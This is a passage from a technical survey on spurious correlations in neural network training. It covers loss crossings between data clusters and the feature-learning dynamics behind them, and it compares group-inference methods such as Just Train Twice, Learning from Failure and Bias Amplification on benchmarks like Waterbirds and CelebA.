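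At the start of training, each cluster's loss falls at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of its variance, regardless of the cluster's size, so the small cluster's loss falls about three times as fast. With small learning rates, however, the cluster with the larger product of data share and standard deviation ends up with the lower loss. This product is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.25$ for the large cluster and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$ for the small one. The loss curves must therefore cross, and the equations give final losses of about 0.54 for the large cluster and 0.67 for the small one.

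The crossing occurs because the weight vector grows longer during training. If a cluster were alone in the data, its best $Q$ would be $2/(\pi\Delta)$, which is 0.64 for the small cluster and 6.4 for the large one. During training, $Q$ rises from near zero to about 1.6. At first, this growth lowers the loss on both clusters. Once $Q$ passes 0.64, the small cluster's loss rises while the large cluster's keeps falling.

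With the shift restored, the student learns the spurious direction before any of this happens, and the curves can cross twice. In Jain and colleagues' example of a double crossing, the large cluster has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the small cluster has 25% and a variance of 0.5. Most labels are positive in both clusters, by a wider margin in the large one. Moving the weights along the shift raises the output on one cluster and lowers it on the other, so it can't help both.

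| Phase of training | What gives a cluster the lower loss | Cluster ahead in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns the spurious direction | Uneven labels, a large share of the data, low variance | Large |
| Student begins to learn the rule | High variance | Small |
| Student approaches convergence | High product of share and standard deviation (0.24 against 0.18) | Large |

In the first phase, the large cluster's loss drops from 1 to about 0.90, and the small cluster's rises to about 1.11. Fazla and Hashemi derive the same early rise in loss for minority groups, though here it affects a whole cluster.

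At three successive checkpoints saved from this run, the worse-off cluster would be the small one, then the large one, then the small one again, even though the data distribution never changed. Each result would be correct for its own checkpoint but would not be a property of the dataset. Jain and colleagues point out that this could confound methods that take their information about groups from early training, such as those of Liu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. Even in the example without a shift, where the data contain no spurious feature, the loss gap opens, closes and reverses.

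### Crossings in trained networks

The linear student is very different from an image classifier, so Jain and colleagues also looked for crossings in neural networks. They trained a two-layer network to detect whether an MNIST digit had been rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one cluster and 5 to 9 as the other. They scaled the pixel values as a proxy for changing the variance. When a tenth of the data had five times the pixel scale of the rest, the network did better on that tenth at first and worse later. When they also made the labels uneven by rotating 30% of the images in one cluster and 70% in the other, a second crossing appeared, as the theory predicts. The curves are averages over 100 runs.

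Another experiment used eight classes from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, sorted into two clusters by brightness. When the bright cluster made up 20% of the data, the network again favoured it early in training and the other cluster late. When the clusters' shares of the data were varied, the curves for different shares almost coincided for most of training and separated only towards the end, which fits the claim that a cluster's share matters late.

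The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Jain and colleagues added one layer to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only that layer, using one attribute as the label and another to define the clusters. They show crossings for three pairs of attributes, such as predicting eyeglasses with clusters defined by bags under the eyes, and report that several other pairs had none. Because each cluster contains examples of both labels, the result doesn't establish that the gap between a majority and a minority group of one class reverses on CelebA.

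Double crossings also appeared in test error when networks of two to five layers were trained on synthetic data, and when SGD was replaced with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's updates. With a strong penalty on large weights, however, the high-variance cluster kept its advantage at the end of training. This agrees with the explanation in terms of $Q$, since the penalty keeps the weight vector short. It also means that a routine training setting can determine which cluster appears worse off when measured late in training.

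### How a spurious feature slows the core feature

In the linear model, the two directions barely interfere, and the student needs about 20 time units to learn the true rule with or without a shortcut. They do interfere in a network trained on the logistic loss, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured this interference in *Complexity Matters*, using data in which they could set the difficulty of each feature separately.

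Each input is a list of $n$ values of $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is a function of $c$ of these values and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of $s$ other values and agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the majority group. In one version, both features are parities, or products of their values. Knowing all but one of the values doesn't help predict the product. The other version uses staircase functions, which depend on the sign of a sum like $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. A network can learn these one term at a time, and Qiu and colleagues consider this closer to what happens with real data. In both versions, a feature that depends on more values is harder to learn.

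For parities, the gradient at the start of training is larger on the spurious values than on the core values, by a factor that grows like $(2\lambda-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$. With a spurious parity of four values ($s=4$) and a core parity of ten ($c=10$), this factor is on the order of $n^3$, so the network learns the spurious feature long before the core feature.

Suppose it has done so and has learned nothing else. The output that minimises the loss is then $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ times the spurious feature, which amounts to a confidence of exactly $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.9$, the network assigns a probability of 90% to the label that usually accompanies the feature. The remaining error, which scales each example's gradient, is $1-\lambda$ on the majority and $\lambda$ on the minority. Weighted by the groups' shares, the total is

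$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without the spurious correlation, the network would still predict 50% on every example, and the total would be $\tfrac12$. The spurious correlation therefore multiplies the gradient towards the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is 0.96 for a 60% majority, 0.64 for 80%, 0.36 for 90% and 0.04 for 99%. The two terms in the sum are equal, so a 10% minority supplies half of the remaining gradient towards the core feature.

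The factor applies when the network is just starting to learn the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' formula for later stages, the slowdown eases as the network becomes confident about the core feature, with the factor rising from 0.36 to about 0.6 for a 90% majority.

Qiu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of 100 neurons needed more epochs to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was easier or more strongly correlated with the label. A spurious feature almost as difficult as the core feature still caused a delay. Correlation made little difference up to about $\lambda = 0.8$, after which the training time rose steeply. They suggest that below this threshold the spurious feature's initial gradient may not exceed the core feature's, and that above it the network has more trouble unlearning what it has learned. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually fitted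 the core feature perfectly.

The order of learning is also less tidy than the parity case suggests. With staircase functions, the network learned terms of both features over the same period, and no checkpoint separated a spurious stage from a core stage. (Group inference from early checkpoints did poorly on the harder versions of this data.)

### How long the minority stays misclassified

If the core feature is learned slowly but not blocked, it should overtake the spurious feature at some point, and LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate when this happens in their XOR model. Their main theorem covers only a vanishing minority, but they also give a simplified calculation for a minority with a fixed share of the data. Their paper uses $\lambda$ for the minority's share, but here it remains the majority's.

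Once the spurious feature dominates the predictions, its weight $w$ changes at each step by about

$$\eta\, w\,\big(\lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the logistic function, $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the typical size of the margins, positive on the majority and negative on the minority. Growth stops when $\psi(\bar\gamma) = \lambda$, which happens at $\gamma^* = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, the same value as in Qiu and colleagues' analysis. If the minority's share is vanishingly small, the network doesn't reach this point in the period that the theorem covers. If the share is fixed, it does. Any overshoot then makes the spurious weight shrink, and the core feature has room to grow.

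For a single idealised neuron that starts at this balance point, the core weight grows exponentially from its initial size $w_0$ and catches up with the spurious weight after

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*},$$

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0 = 0.001$, this is about 18 for a 90% majority and 84 for a 99% majority. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full proof for whole networks open. In their simulations with 100 input values and a sufficiently large minority, several neurons began to pick up the XOR rule around step 500, and the network went on to classify both groups perfectly.

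In the XOR model, the first phase lasts on the order of $\log\log d / \eta$ steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar treat this as a lower bound on when Just Train Twice should save its first model. The bound includes an unknown constant, so it can't be converted into epochs for Waterbirds. The crossing time suggests an upper limit, because after the core feature has taken over, the minority no longer stands out among the errors.

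Learning of the spurious and core features still overlaps within this window. In the first steps, the spurious weights in some neurons have the wrong sign relative to the second layer and have to change direction, and learning of the two features is entangled. The core weights also grow for the rest of the first phase, before suppression begins. With a fixed minority share, the two overlap again later, when the spurious weight falls while the core weight rises.

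### Relying on a feature and representing it

Qiu and colleagues found that a network usually retains the spurious feature even after the core feature has taken over and the gap has closed. A network *relies* on a feature if changing the feature changes its predictions. It *represents* the feature if a simple classifier can detect the feature from the network's internal activations. Performance gaps depend on reliance, and a network can represent a feature while relying on it little or not at all.

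Qiu and colleagues measured reliance and representation separately. For reliance, they correlated the network's predictions with each feature on data in which all groups were equally common. For representation, they froze all but the network's last layer, retrained that layer on balanced data to predict one of the features, and recorded how well it did, which they call *decoded correlation*. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the decoded correlation of the spurious feature stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. With $\lambda$ around 0.6, it declined as the network learned the core feature better.

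Part of the explanation is that the two features occupy different neurons. In the Boolean tasks, some neurons put most of their weight on the spurious values early in training and continued to do so. The core feature emerged in other neurons that had not taken part in the early learning. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the gradient on the core values in a spurious neuron is zero late in training, so these neurons stay tied to the spurious feature. A very small network might then have too few neurons left to learn the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the same division into two subnetworks.

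For image networks, the evidence covers only the last layer. In a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues counted 135 neurons with substantial weight after retraining to predict the bird and 72 after retraining to predict the background. Only 6 neurons were in both sets. Removing those 6 lowered the score for the bird from 0.834 to 0.779 and the score for the background from 0.826 to 0.816.

The loss function explains why the spurious subnetwork keeps some influence. Let the core subnetwork contribute $\gamma_c$ towards the correct label in every example, and let the spurious subnetwork contribute $\gamma_s$ towards it in majority examples and against it in minority examples. The average loss is

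$$-\lambda\log\psi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log\psi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

For any finite $\gamma_c$, the best $\gamma_s$ is greater than zero. With a 90% majority, it is 2.2 when the network has not learned the core feature at all and about 1.1 when $\gamma_c = 5$. Increasing $\gamma_c$ further barely reduces it.

At $\gamma_c = 5$, the margins are 6.1 on the majority and 3.9 on the minority. Accuracy is 100% on both, so the accuracy gap is zero. The loss gap is about 0.018, which would be easy to overlook, although the minority's loss is still nine times the majority's. If a bird is half hidden and the core subnetwork contributes only 0.5, the spurious contribution of 1.1 outweighs it and the background determines the answer, a reliance that a test set of clear pictures would not reveal.

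Conversely, a large gap does not show that the network has failed to learn the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, predictions correlated more strongly with the core feature throughout training. The improvement was largest early on, when the original network relied heavily on the spurious feature. The hidden layers therefore already contained more of the core feature than the original predictions suggested. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight on core neurons was 1.58 times that on spurious neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Even retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised the ratio to 3.56. Because retraining did not change the hidden layers, they still contained the spurious feature, but it had almost no effect on the output after retraining on balanced data.

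On the usual benchmarks, the network has already learned some of the core representation before the training run begins. Qiu and colleagues note that networks pretrained on ImageNet often have a high decoded correlation with the core feature from the outset, and found them much less sensitive to how easy or how strongly correlated the spurious feature was. On Waterbirds, a network that starts from random weights does not learn to recognise the birds. A gap may therefore close on this dataset more because the last layer learns to use existing features than because the network learns new ones, as it does in the Boolean and XOR models.

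Whether a spurious feature persists also depends on the optimiser. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data with a core feature of eight values, a spurious feature of one value and a 90% majority. The network kept the spurious feature under SGD, but under Adam it learned the feature early and soon forgot it. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For a simpler problem with two informative inputs, they prove that gradient descent ends up using only one, whereas a simplified version of Adam uses both. Muon had the opposite effect in the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, so results for one optimiser don't reliably apply to another.

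### Fresh data at every step

In the theories of Jain and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar, and in most of Qiu and colleagues' Boolean experiments, the network trains on new examples at every step. It therefore performs equally well on training data and new data, and it can get minority examples right only by learning something that holds for all of them. With a fixed training set, the delay in learning the core feature can become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues limited the parity task to 20,000 examples, many runs with a difficult, strongly correlated spurious feature ended with a low core correlation. Repeated passes also let the network memorise examples, which can close the gap on the training data but not on new data, as in Sagawa and colleagues' run on Waterbirds.

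## Finding groups from the errors of an early or deliberately biased model

On a fixed training set, a network's errors identify minority examples only until the network memorises them. Just Train Twice stops training its identification model before this happens and uses that model's errors. Learning from Failure and Bias Amplification change how the identification model learns, so that it keeps getting minority examples wrong for longer.

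### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues begin with standard training, but only for $T$ epochs. They then run this identification model, $\hat f_{\text{id}}$, over its own training data and collect the examples it gets wrong in an error set,

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

Next, they build a second training set that contains each member of $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once, and train a new model on it. Apart from a constant factor, the new model minimises

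$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i \in E}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

If the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for most members of $E$, it is less predictive in the second training set, and the core feature becomes more useful.

The best settings were $T = 60$ epochs and a factor of $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$ on Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 on the two text datasets. The Waterbirds model was still making errors after 60 epochs because it had a very small learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group annotations. The method depends heavily on those annotations. When *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reran it on four datasets without them, it improved on standard training only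 on MNIST.

The table gives the worst-group test accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the accuracy gap between standard training and group DRO the method closes.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
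| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA. The result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there. The gain on MultiNLI may not be reliable. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) reran the method and got only 68.1% on MultiNLI, barely above standard training, compared with 86.8% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA.

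### What the error sets contain

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues defined the worst group as the one with the lowest test accuracy under standard training, and checked how well the error set captured it.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training set flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
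| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

The last column can be calculated from the recall, the precision and the group's share of the data. On MultiNLI, the identification model misclassified almost a third of the training set, and the worst group was only 2.2 times as common among those errors as in the whole dataset.

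On Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means that the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and a precision of 19.1% means that it has about 257 images in total. We can use the enrichment figures from Liu and colleagues to estimate the make-up of the rest of the error set and of the second training set, in which each image from the error set appears 100 times.

| Group | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of group flagged | Share of second training set |
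|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | 69 | 37% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | 136 | 13% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% | 13% |

More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds are the rarer class, and a briefly trained model tends to predict "landbird" when its confidence is low. As a result, the error set isolates the minority group much better among landbirds than among waterbirds. About 95% of the flagged landbirds are in the minority group, landbirds on water, so a person looking through them would quickly notice the water. Only about a quarter of the flagged waterbirds are in the minority group, waterbirds on land.

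These estimates can be roughly compared with the results of Kumar's blurring method. For both minority groups together, the error set has a recall of about 49% and a precision of 46%, against 70.4% and 36.6% for blurring. The error set contains more of the waterbirds on land (87.5% against 69.6%) but far fewer of the landbirds on water (37% against 70.7%). Kumar's figures come from a single run of a differently trained network, so small differences mean little, but the difference for landbirds on water is large.

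The rarer class dominates the other error sets too. On CelebA, the enrichment is 10.44 for blond men and 5.42 for blond women, but blond women make up about three quarters of the error set because they outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1. Women without blond hair, the second minority group, are almost absent, with an enrichment of 0.01. On CivilComments, the enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments, whichever identity they mention, and below 0.1 for all groups of non-toxic comments. The identification model seems to have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so the high recall for the worst group reflects the rarity of the toxic label more than the mention of an identity.

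### Proportions matter more than particular images

Upweighting could help because the flagged images are especially instructive or because it changes the proportions of the groups. To find out which, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, which suggests that the proportions matter most. The swap is a weak test for the worst group, though, because the error set already contains 49 of that group's 56 images, and any other choice of 49 would include at least 42 of the same ones.

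Liu and colleagues also tried a looser swap, which did more harm. They replaced the flagged images whose background matches the bird with random matching images, ignoring the type of bird, and worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. This fits the same explanation, because the swap also changed the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds. Nearly all the matching images in the error set are waterbirds, while 77% of those in the dataset are landbirds.

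Most surprisingly, removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points to 80.7%, even though the spurious feature helps the model classify these images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the waterbird class. A more specific reason may be that the removal creates a new spurious correlation in the opposite direction. Based on the estimated group sizes, waterbirds appear in 67% of the images with a water background and 56% of those with a land background in the full second training set, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird. If waterbirds on water lose their extra weight and the factor stays at 100, the set contains about 7,000 copies of landbirds on water but only 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds then make up 87% of the images with a water background, and the second model can learn to associate water with landbirds.

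Knowing exactly which images are in the minority does not prevent this. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used the true annotations to upweight all the minority images by the same factor (on Waterbirds, these are the images whose background does not match the bird). Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% that they got with the flawed error sets. On Waterbirds, no single factor can balance the birds on both backgrounds, because landbirds on water need a factor of about 6 to match the number of waterbirds on water, while waterbirds on land need a factor of about 62 to match the number of landbirds on land.

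The final model's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a method has found the minority group. An error set with many majority images can produce a better model than a perfect list of minority images if those majority images offset a class imbalance.

### Following the highest losses

Just Train Twice computes its error set once. It might seem better to keep updating the set as the second model improves, and an older method does something similar. It minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a quantity from finance that describes the average outcome in the worst cases. At level $\alpha$, the objective is

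$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this average is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the worst group's loss. Computing it requires no group annotations.

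In practice, the method gained little. Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.2, or 959 images. Even if these included all 56 waterbirds on land, 94% of the weight would go to other groups. The set also changed constantly during training, and at some points it contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ equalled the share of blond men in the data. The set then had slightly higher precision than the error set of Just Train Twice, but it was so small that it contained only 13% of the blond men.

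Liu and colleagues tested whether the constant updating was the problem by adding it to Just Train Twice. They trained the identification model for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the second model's current errors, retuning the other settings for each $K$. Frequent updates clearly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, to 77.1% for $K = 10$ and 72.1% for $K = 20$, but rarer updates did not lower it (86.8% for $K = 30$ and 88.6% for $K = 50$).

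They leave the reason open, but a feedback loop would explain it. Extra weight helps the second model fit the waterbirds on land. These images then drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight, so the model gets them wrong again, while other images take their place in the set. The second model's errors therefore reflect the current weights at least as much as the spurious feature. An identification model trained without the new weights does not have this problem.

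### Learning from Failure

An identification model can also keep its errors without early stopping. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on an experiment with a version of Colored MNIST that has ten digits and ten colours, with the digit and the colour matching in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit had an accuracy of 50.3% on test images where all digit-colour combinations were equally common, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to recognise the colour, so that the digit became the spurious feature, reached 99.97%. The same correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn.

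The training losses followed the same pattern. With colour as the spurious feature, the minority's loss first rose, as Fazla and Hashemi's theory predicts, and fell only after the majority's loss was close to zero. When the spurious and core features were swapped, the two groups' losses were almost indistinguishable. Errors can therefore reveal a spurious feature only if the network learns it more easily than the core feature.

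Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first is the identification model, which Nam and colleagues bias on purpose with a loss called generalised cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. The gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Under cross-entropy, the strength with which an example pushes up the output for its correct label is $1-p$, so the examples that the network gets most wrong push hardest. The extra factor takes most of that push away. Nam and colleagues use $q = 0.7$.

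| Probability of correct label, $p$ | Push under cross-entropy, $1-p$ | Factor, $p^{0.7}$ | Push under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An example at $p = 0.1$ has nine times as much influence as one at $p = 0.9$ under cross-entropy, but only about twice as much under the new loss. Under the new loss, an example at $p = 0.01$ has hardly any influence.

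The effect builds up over training. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature, from data with a 90% majority. Cross-entropy holds its confidence at 90%, as in the analysis by Qiu and colleagues. Under generalised cross-entropy, the odds that minimise the loss rise from 9:1 to $9^{1/(1-q)}$:1, or about 1,500:1, which is a confidence of 99.93%. The remaining gradient towards the core feature is about 150 times smaller than under cross-entropy, so the network can train for a long time without unlearning the spurious feature.

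The second network trains on the same batches with cross-entropy, but it multiplies each example's loss by a *relative difficulty* weight,

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network on that example. (Nam and colleagues average each loss over recent epochs to keep the weights stable.) Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a minority image a probability of 0.05 and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a majority image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22, and the weight is 0.04. The minority image then counts 19 times as much as the majority image, so a 5% minority has about the same total weight as the other 95%.

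These weights change at every step. This doesn't cause the problem that frequent updates caused in Just Train Twice, because the biased network never trains on the reweighted data, and its loss on a minority image stays high even after the second network has learned that image.

Nam and colleagues mostly report accuracy on test data with all combinations equally common, not worst-group accuracy. On Colored MNIST with a 99.5% majority, their method raised this accuracy from 35.3% for standard training to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for their run of group DRO. For hair colour on CelebA, it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 84.2%, compared with 85.4% for group DRO. These gains depended on the special loss used to train the biased model. When an ordinary cross-entropy model replaced the biased one on Colored MNIST with a 99% majority, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training, compared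 with 74.0% for the full method. An ordinary model that trains to the end learns part of the core feature, so its losses can no longer be used to identify the minority. Just Train Twice avoids this by stopping early.

The method has performed worse when other researchers tested it. Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, while their conference slides give 75.2% and 70.6%. Yang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 0%, taken from an earlier benchmark, on the five-class version of Colored MNIST. The strictness of worst-group accuracy only partly explains that result, since the average accuracy was also just 25%.

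### Keeping the minority out of the biased model

Even with generalised cross-entropy, the biased network learns something from the minority. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this by using known group labels to remove minority examples from the biased network's training data, while the second network still trained on everything. The biased network in this experiment used ordinary cross-entropy. When it trained on the full minority, which was 1% of the data, the second network reached 58.5% accuracy on Colored MNIST. This rose to 73.9% when the biased network trained on only 60% of the minority, and to 81.6% at 20%. When the biased network trained on only 20% of both groups, accuracy was 63.2%, because it needs enough majority examples to learn the spurious feature properly.

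Without group labels, a method must first guess which examples are in the minority. Lee and colleagues briefly train five networks with generalised cross-entropy, each from different random starting weights. Each network flags the examples whose correct label it gives a probability below 0.99, and the biased network is then trained without the examples that at least three networks flagged. The vote helps because a spurious feature such as gender has several visible signs, and different networks pick up different ones, such as lips or hairstyle. On a dataset of cats and dogs in which fur colour was the spurious feature, accuracy was 71.7% for Learning from Failure, 77.0% with one such network and 81.5% with five. The standard deviation between runs fell from 6.6 points with one network to 1.1 with five.

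### Bias Amplification

Li, Liu and Hu keep the network from fitting the minority in another way. During the first stage of their method, they give every training example its own adjustable vector $b_i$, with one entry per class, and add it to the network's output. The first stage minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + s\,b_i,\; y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output and $s$ sets the strength of the auxiliary vectors. All of them start at zero, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights.

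An auxiliary vector affects the loss of only one example, whereas the network's weights affect the loss of every example. The network quickly learns a rule that works for thousands of majority images, so little loss remains for their vectors to reduce. That rule does not reduce the loss on a minority image, so the image's vector keeps growing. Suppose the network's output for a waterbird on land favours "landbird" by 2 units of log-odds. The correct label then has a probability of 12%, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output has a magnitude of 0.88. If the vector adds 3 units in favour of "waterbird", the probability used in the loss rises to 73% and the gradient shrinks to 0.27. The loss on the image is now low, although the network's own output has not changed.

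After $T$ epochs, Li, Liu and Hu remove the vectors and collect the errors the network makes without them. The network's output for the waterbird in the example is still wrong by 2 units, so the waterbird enters the error set. They then upweight the error set as in Just Train Twice, but continue training the same network instead of starting a new one. On Waterbirds, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than starting a new network for every first-stage length they tried.

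As intended, after 20 epochs on Waterbirds, the vectors of minority images were generally further from zero than those of majority images and pointed towards the correct class. On a version of the dataset with equally sized classes and a 90% majority, the separation was wider after 100 epochs than after one.

The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of Just Train Twice, which they ran themselves. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations. They tuned both methods on validation data with group annotations, though they also propose a stopping rule that doesn't need these annotations.

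| Dataset | Just Train Twice | Bias Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% ± 1.6 | 89.2% ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 78.7% ± 1.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% ± 0.9 | 71.2% ± 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 77.7% ± 1.7 | 79.3% ± 2.7 |

The improvement on CivilComments is smaller than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, only part of the improvement comes from the auxiliary vectors. Worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with the vectors turned off ($s = 0$) and between 88.6% and 90.2% with values of $s$ from 0.5 to 100. The vectors make a much larger difference when the first stage runs for too long. After 120 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% without them and 88.5% with $s = 70$. Their main benefit on this dataset is to keep the errors informative for longer, not to make the best error set much better.

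Both generalised cross-entropy and the auxiliary vectors come from research on training with wrong labels, which aims to stop a network from fitting mistakes. Error sets collect both wrongly labelled examples and minority examples, since neither follow the rule that works for the rest of their class. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) found annotation errors in the error sets of Just Train Twice on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In one FEVER pair labelled "entailment", the first sentence says that no promising treatments exist and the second says that effective ones already do. Upweighting such a pair teaches the second model the mistake. Removing outliers from the error set before upweighting improved either worst-group or overall accuracy on each dataset.

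### Minority examples that the model gets right

An error set contains only the examples that the model misclassifies. It therefore misses a minority example if the spurious feature lowers the model's output but the core feature keeps that output on the correct side of the decision boundary, as in the worked example with a 60% majority.

Landbirds on water come close to this case. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that the model's average output for them is on the correct side of the decision boundary from the start, because landbirds are the larger class. Just Train Twice's error set omits about 115 of the 184 landbirds on water. Each omitted image appears once in the second training set, while each flagged image appears 100 times.

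Yang and colleagues found that Just Train Twice also mistook many minority examples for majority examples on other data. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, green leaves are a spurious feature for insects. The method found 82.6% of the minority examples. Accuracy on minority frogs was then higher than with standard training (92.3% against 80.8%), but accuracy on minority insects was much lower (75.0% against 91.7%). Yang and colleagues also applied the upweighting step of Just Train Twice to groups from their own method, SPARE. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, compared with the 83.1% they report for the original method. Both figures vary by about 3.5 points between runs, so this is weak evidence that better groups raised accuracy.

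The problem is worse when there are two spurious features, as in UrbanCars. An image in which only one of them is misleading is unlikely to enter the error set, because the other can offset it. Images in which both are misleading are much more likely to enter it, but they are very rare. Yang and colleagues argue that a small error set needs a large upweighting factor, which can strengthen whichever spurious correlation remains inside it. In the results they list for Just Train Twice, when the identification model had trained for one epoch, accuracy was 8.1 points lower if only the background was misleading and 13.3 points lower if only the object was. After two epochs, the drop was 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 points for the object, so reliance on the background had grown while reliance on the object had fallen.

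Biasing the identification model makes it misclassify more of the minority, but a method can also use information besides errors. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, train a network with generalised cross-entropy and then examine its internal features, one class at a time. They fit a boundary around the examples of a class that the network classifies correctly, and treat examples that lie unusually far out as the minority, even if the network classified them correctly.

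The 0.99 threshold of Lee and colleagues also flags examples that the network classifies correctly with less than 99% confidence, but it flags many majority examples too. On a dataset of faces labelled by age, with gender as the spurious feature, the vote of five networks flagged about 76% of the minority and 8% of the majority. Because the minority was only 1% of the data, about nine in ten flagged images belonged to the majority.

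## Finding groups by clustering outputs or by searching for unstable correlations

A model's outputs contain more information than its errors do. If the outputs for one class form two clumps, the clumps can reveal a minority group even when the model classifies every member of that group correctly. SPARE ("separate early and resample"), which Yang and colleagues based on their theory of early training, looks for such clumps. Other methods search for a way to divide the data so that a feature predicts the label well in one part and badly in the other.

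### Clustering the outputs of each class

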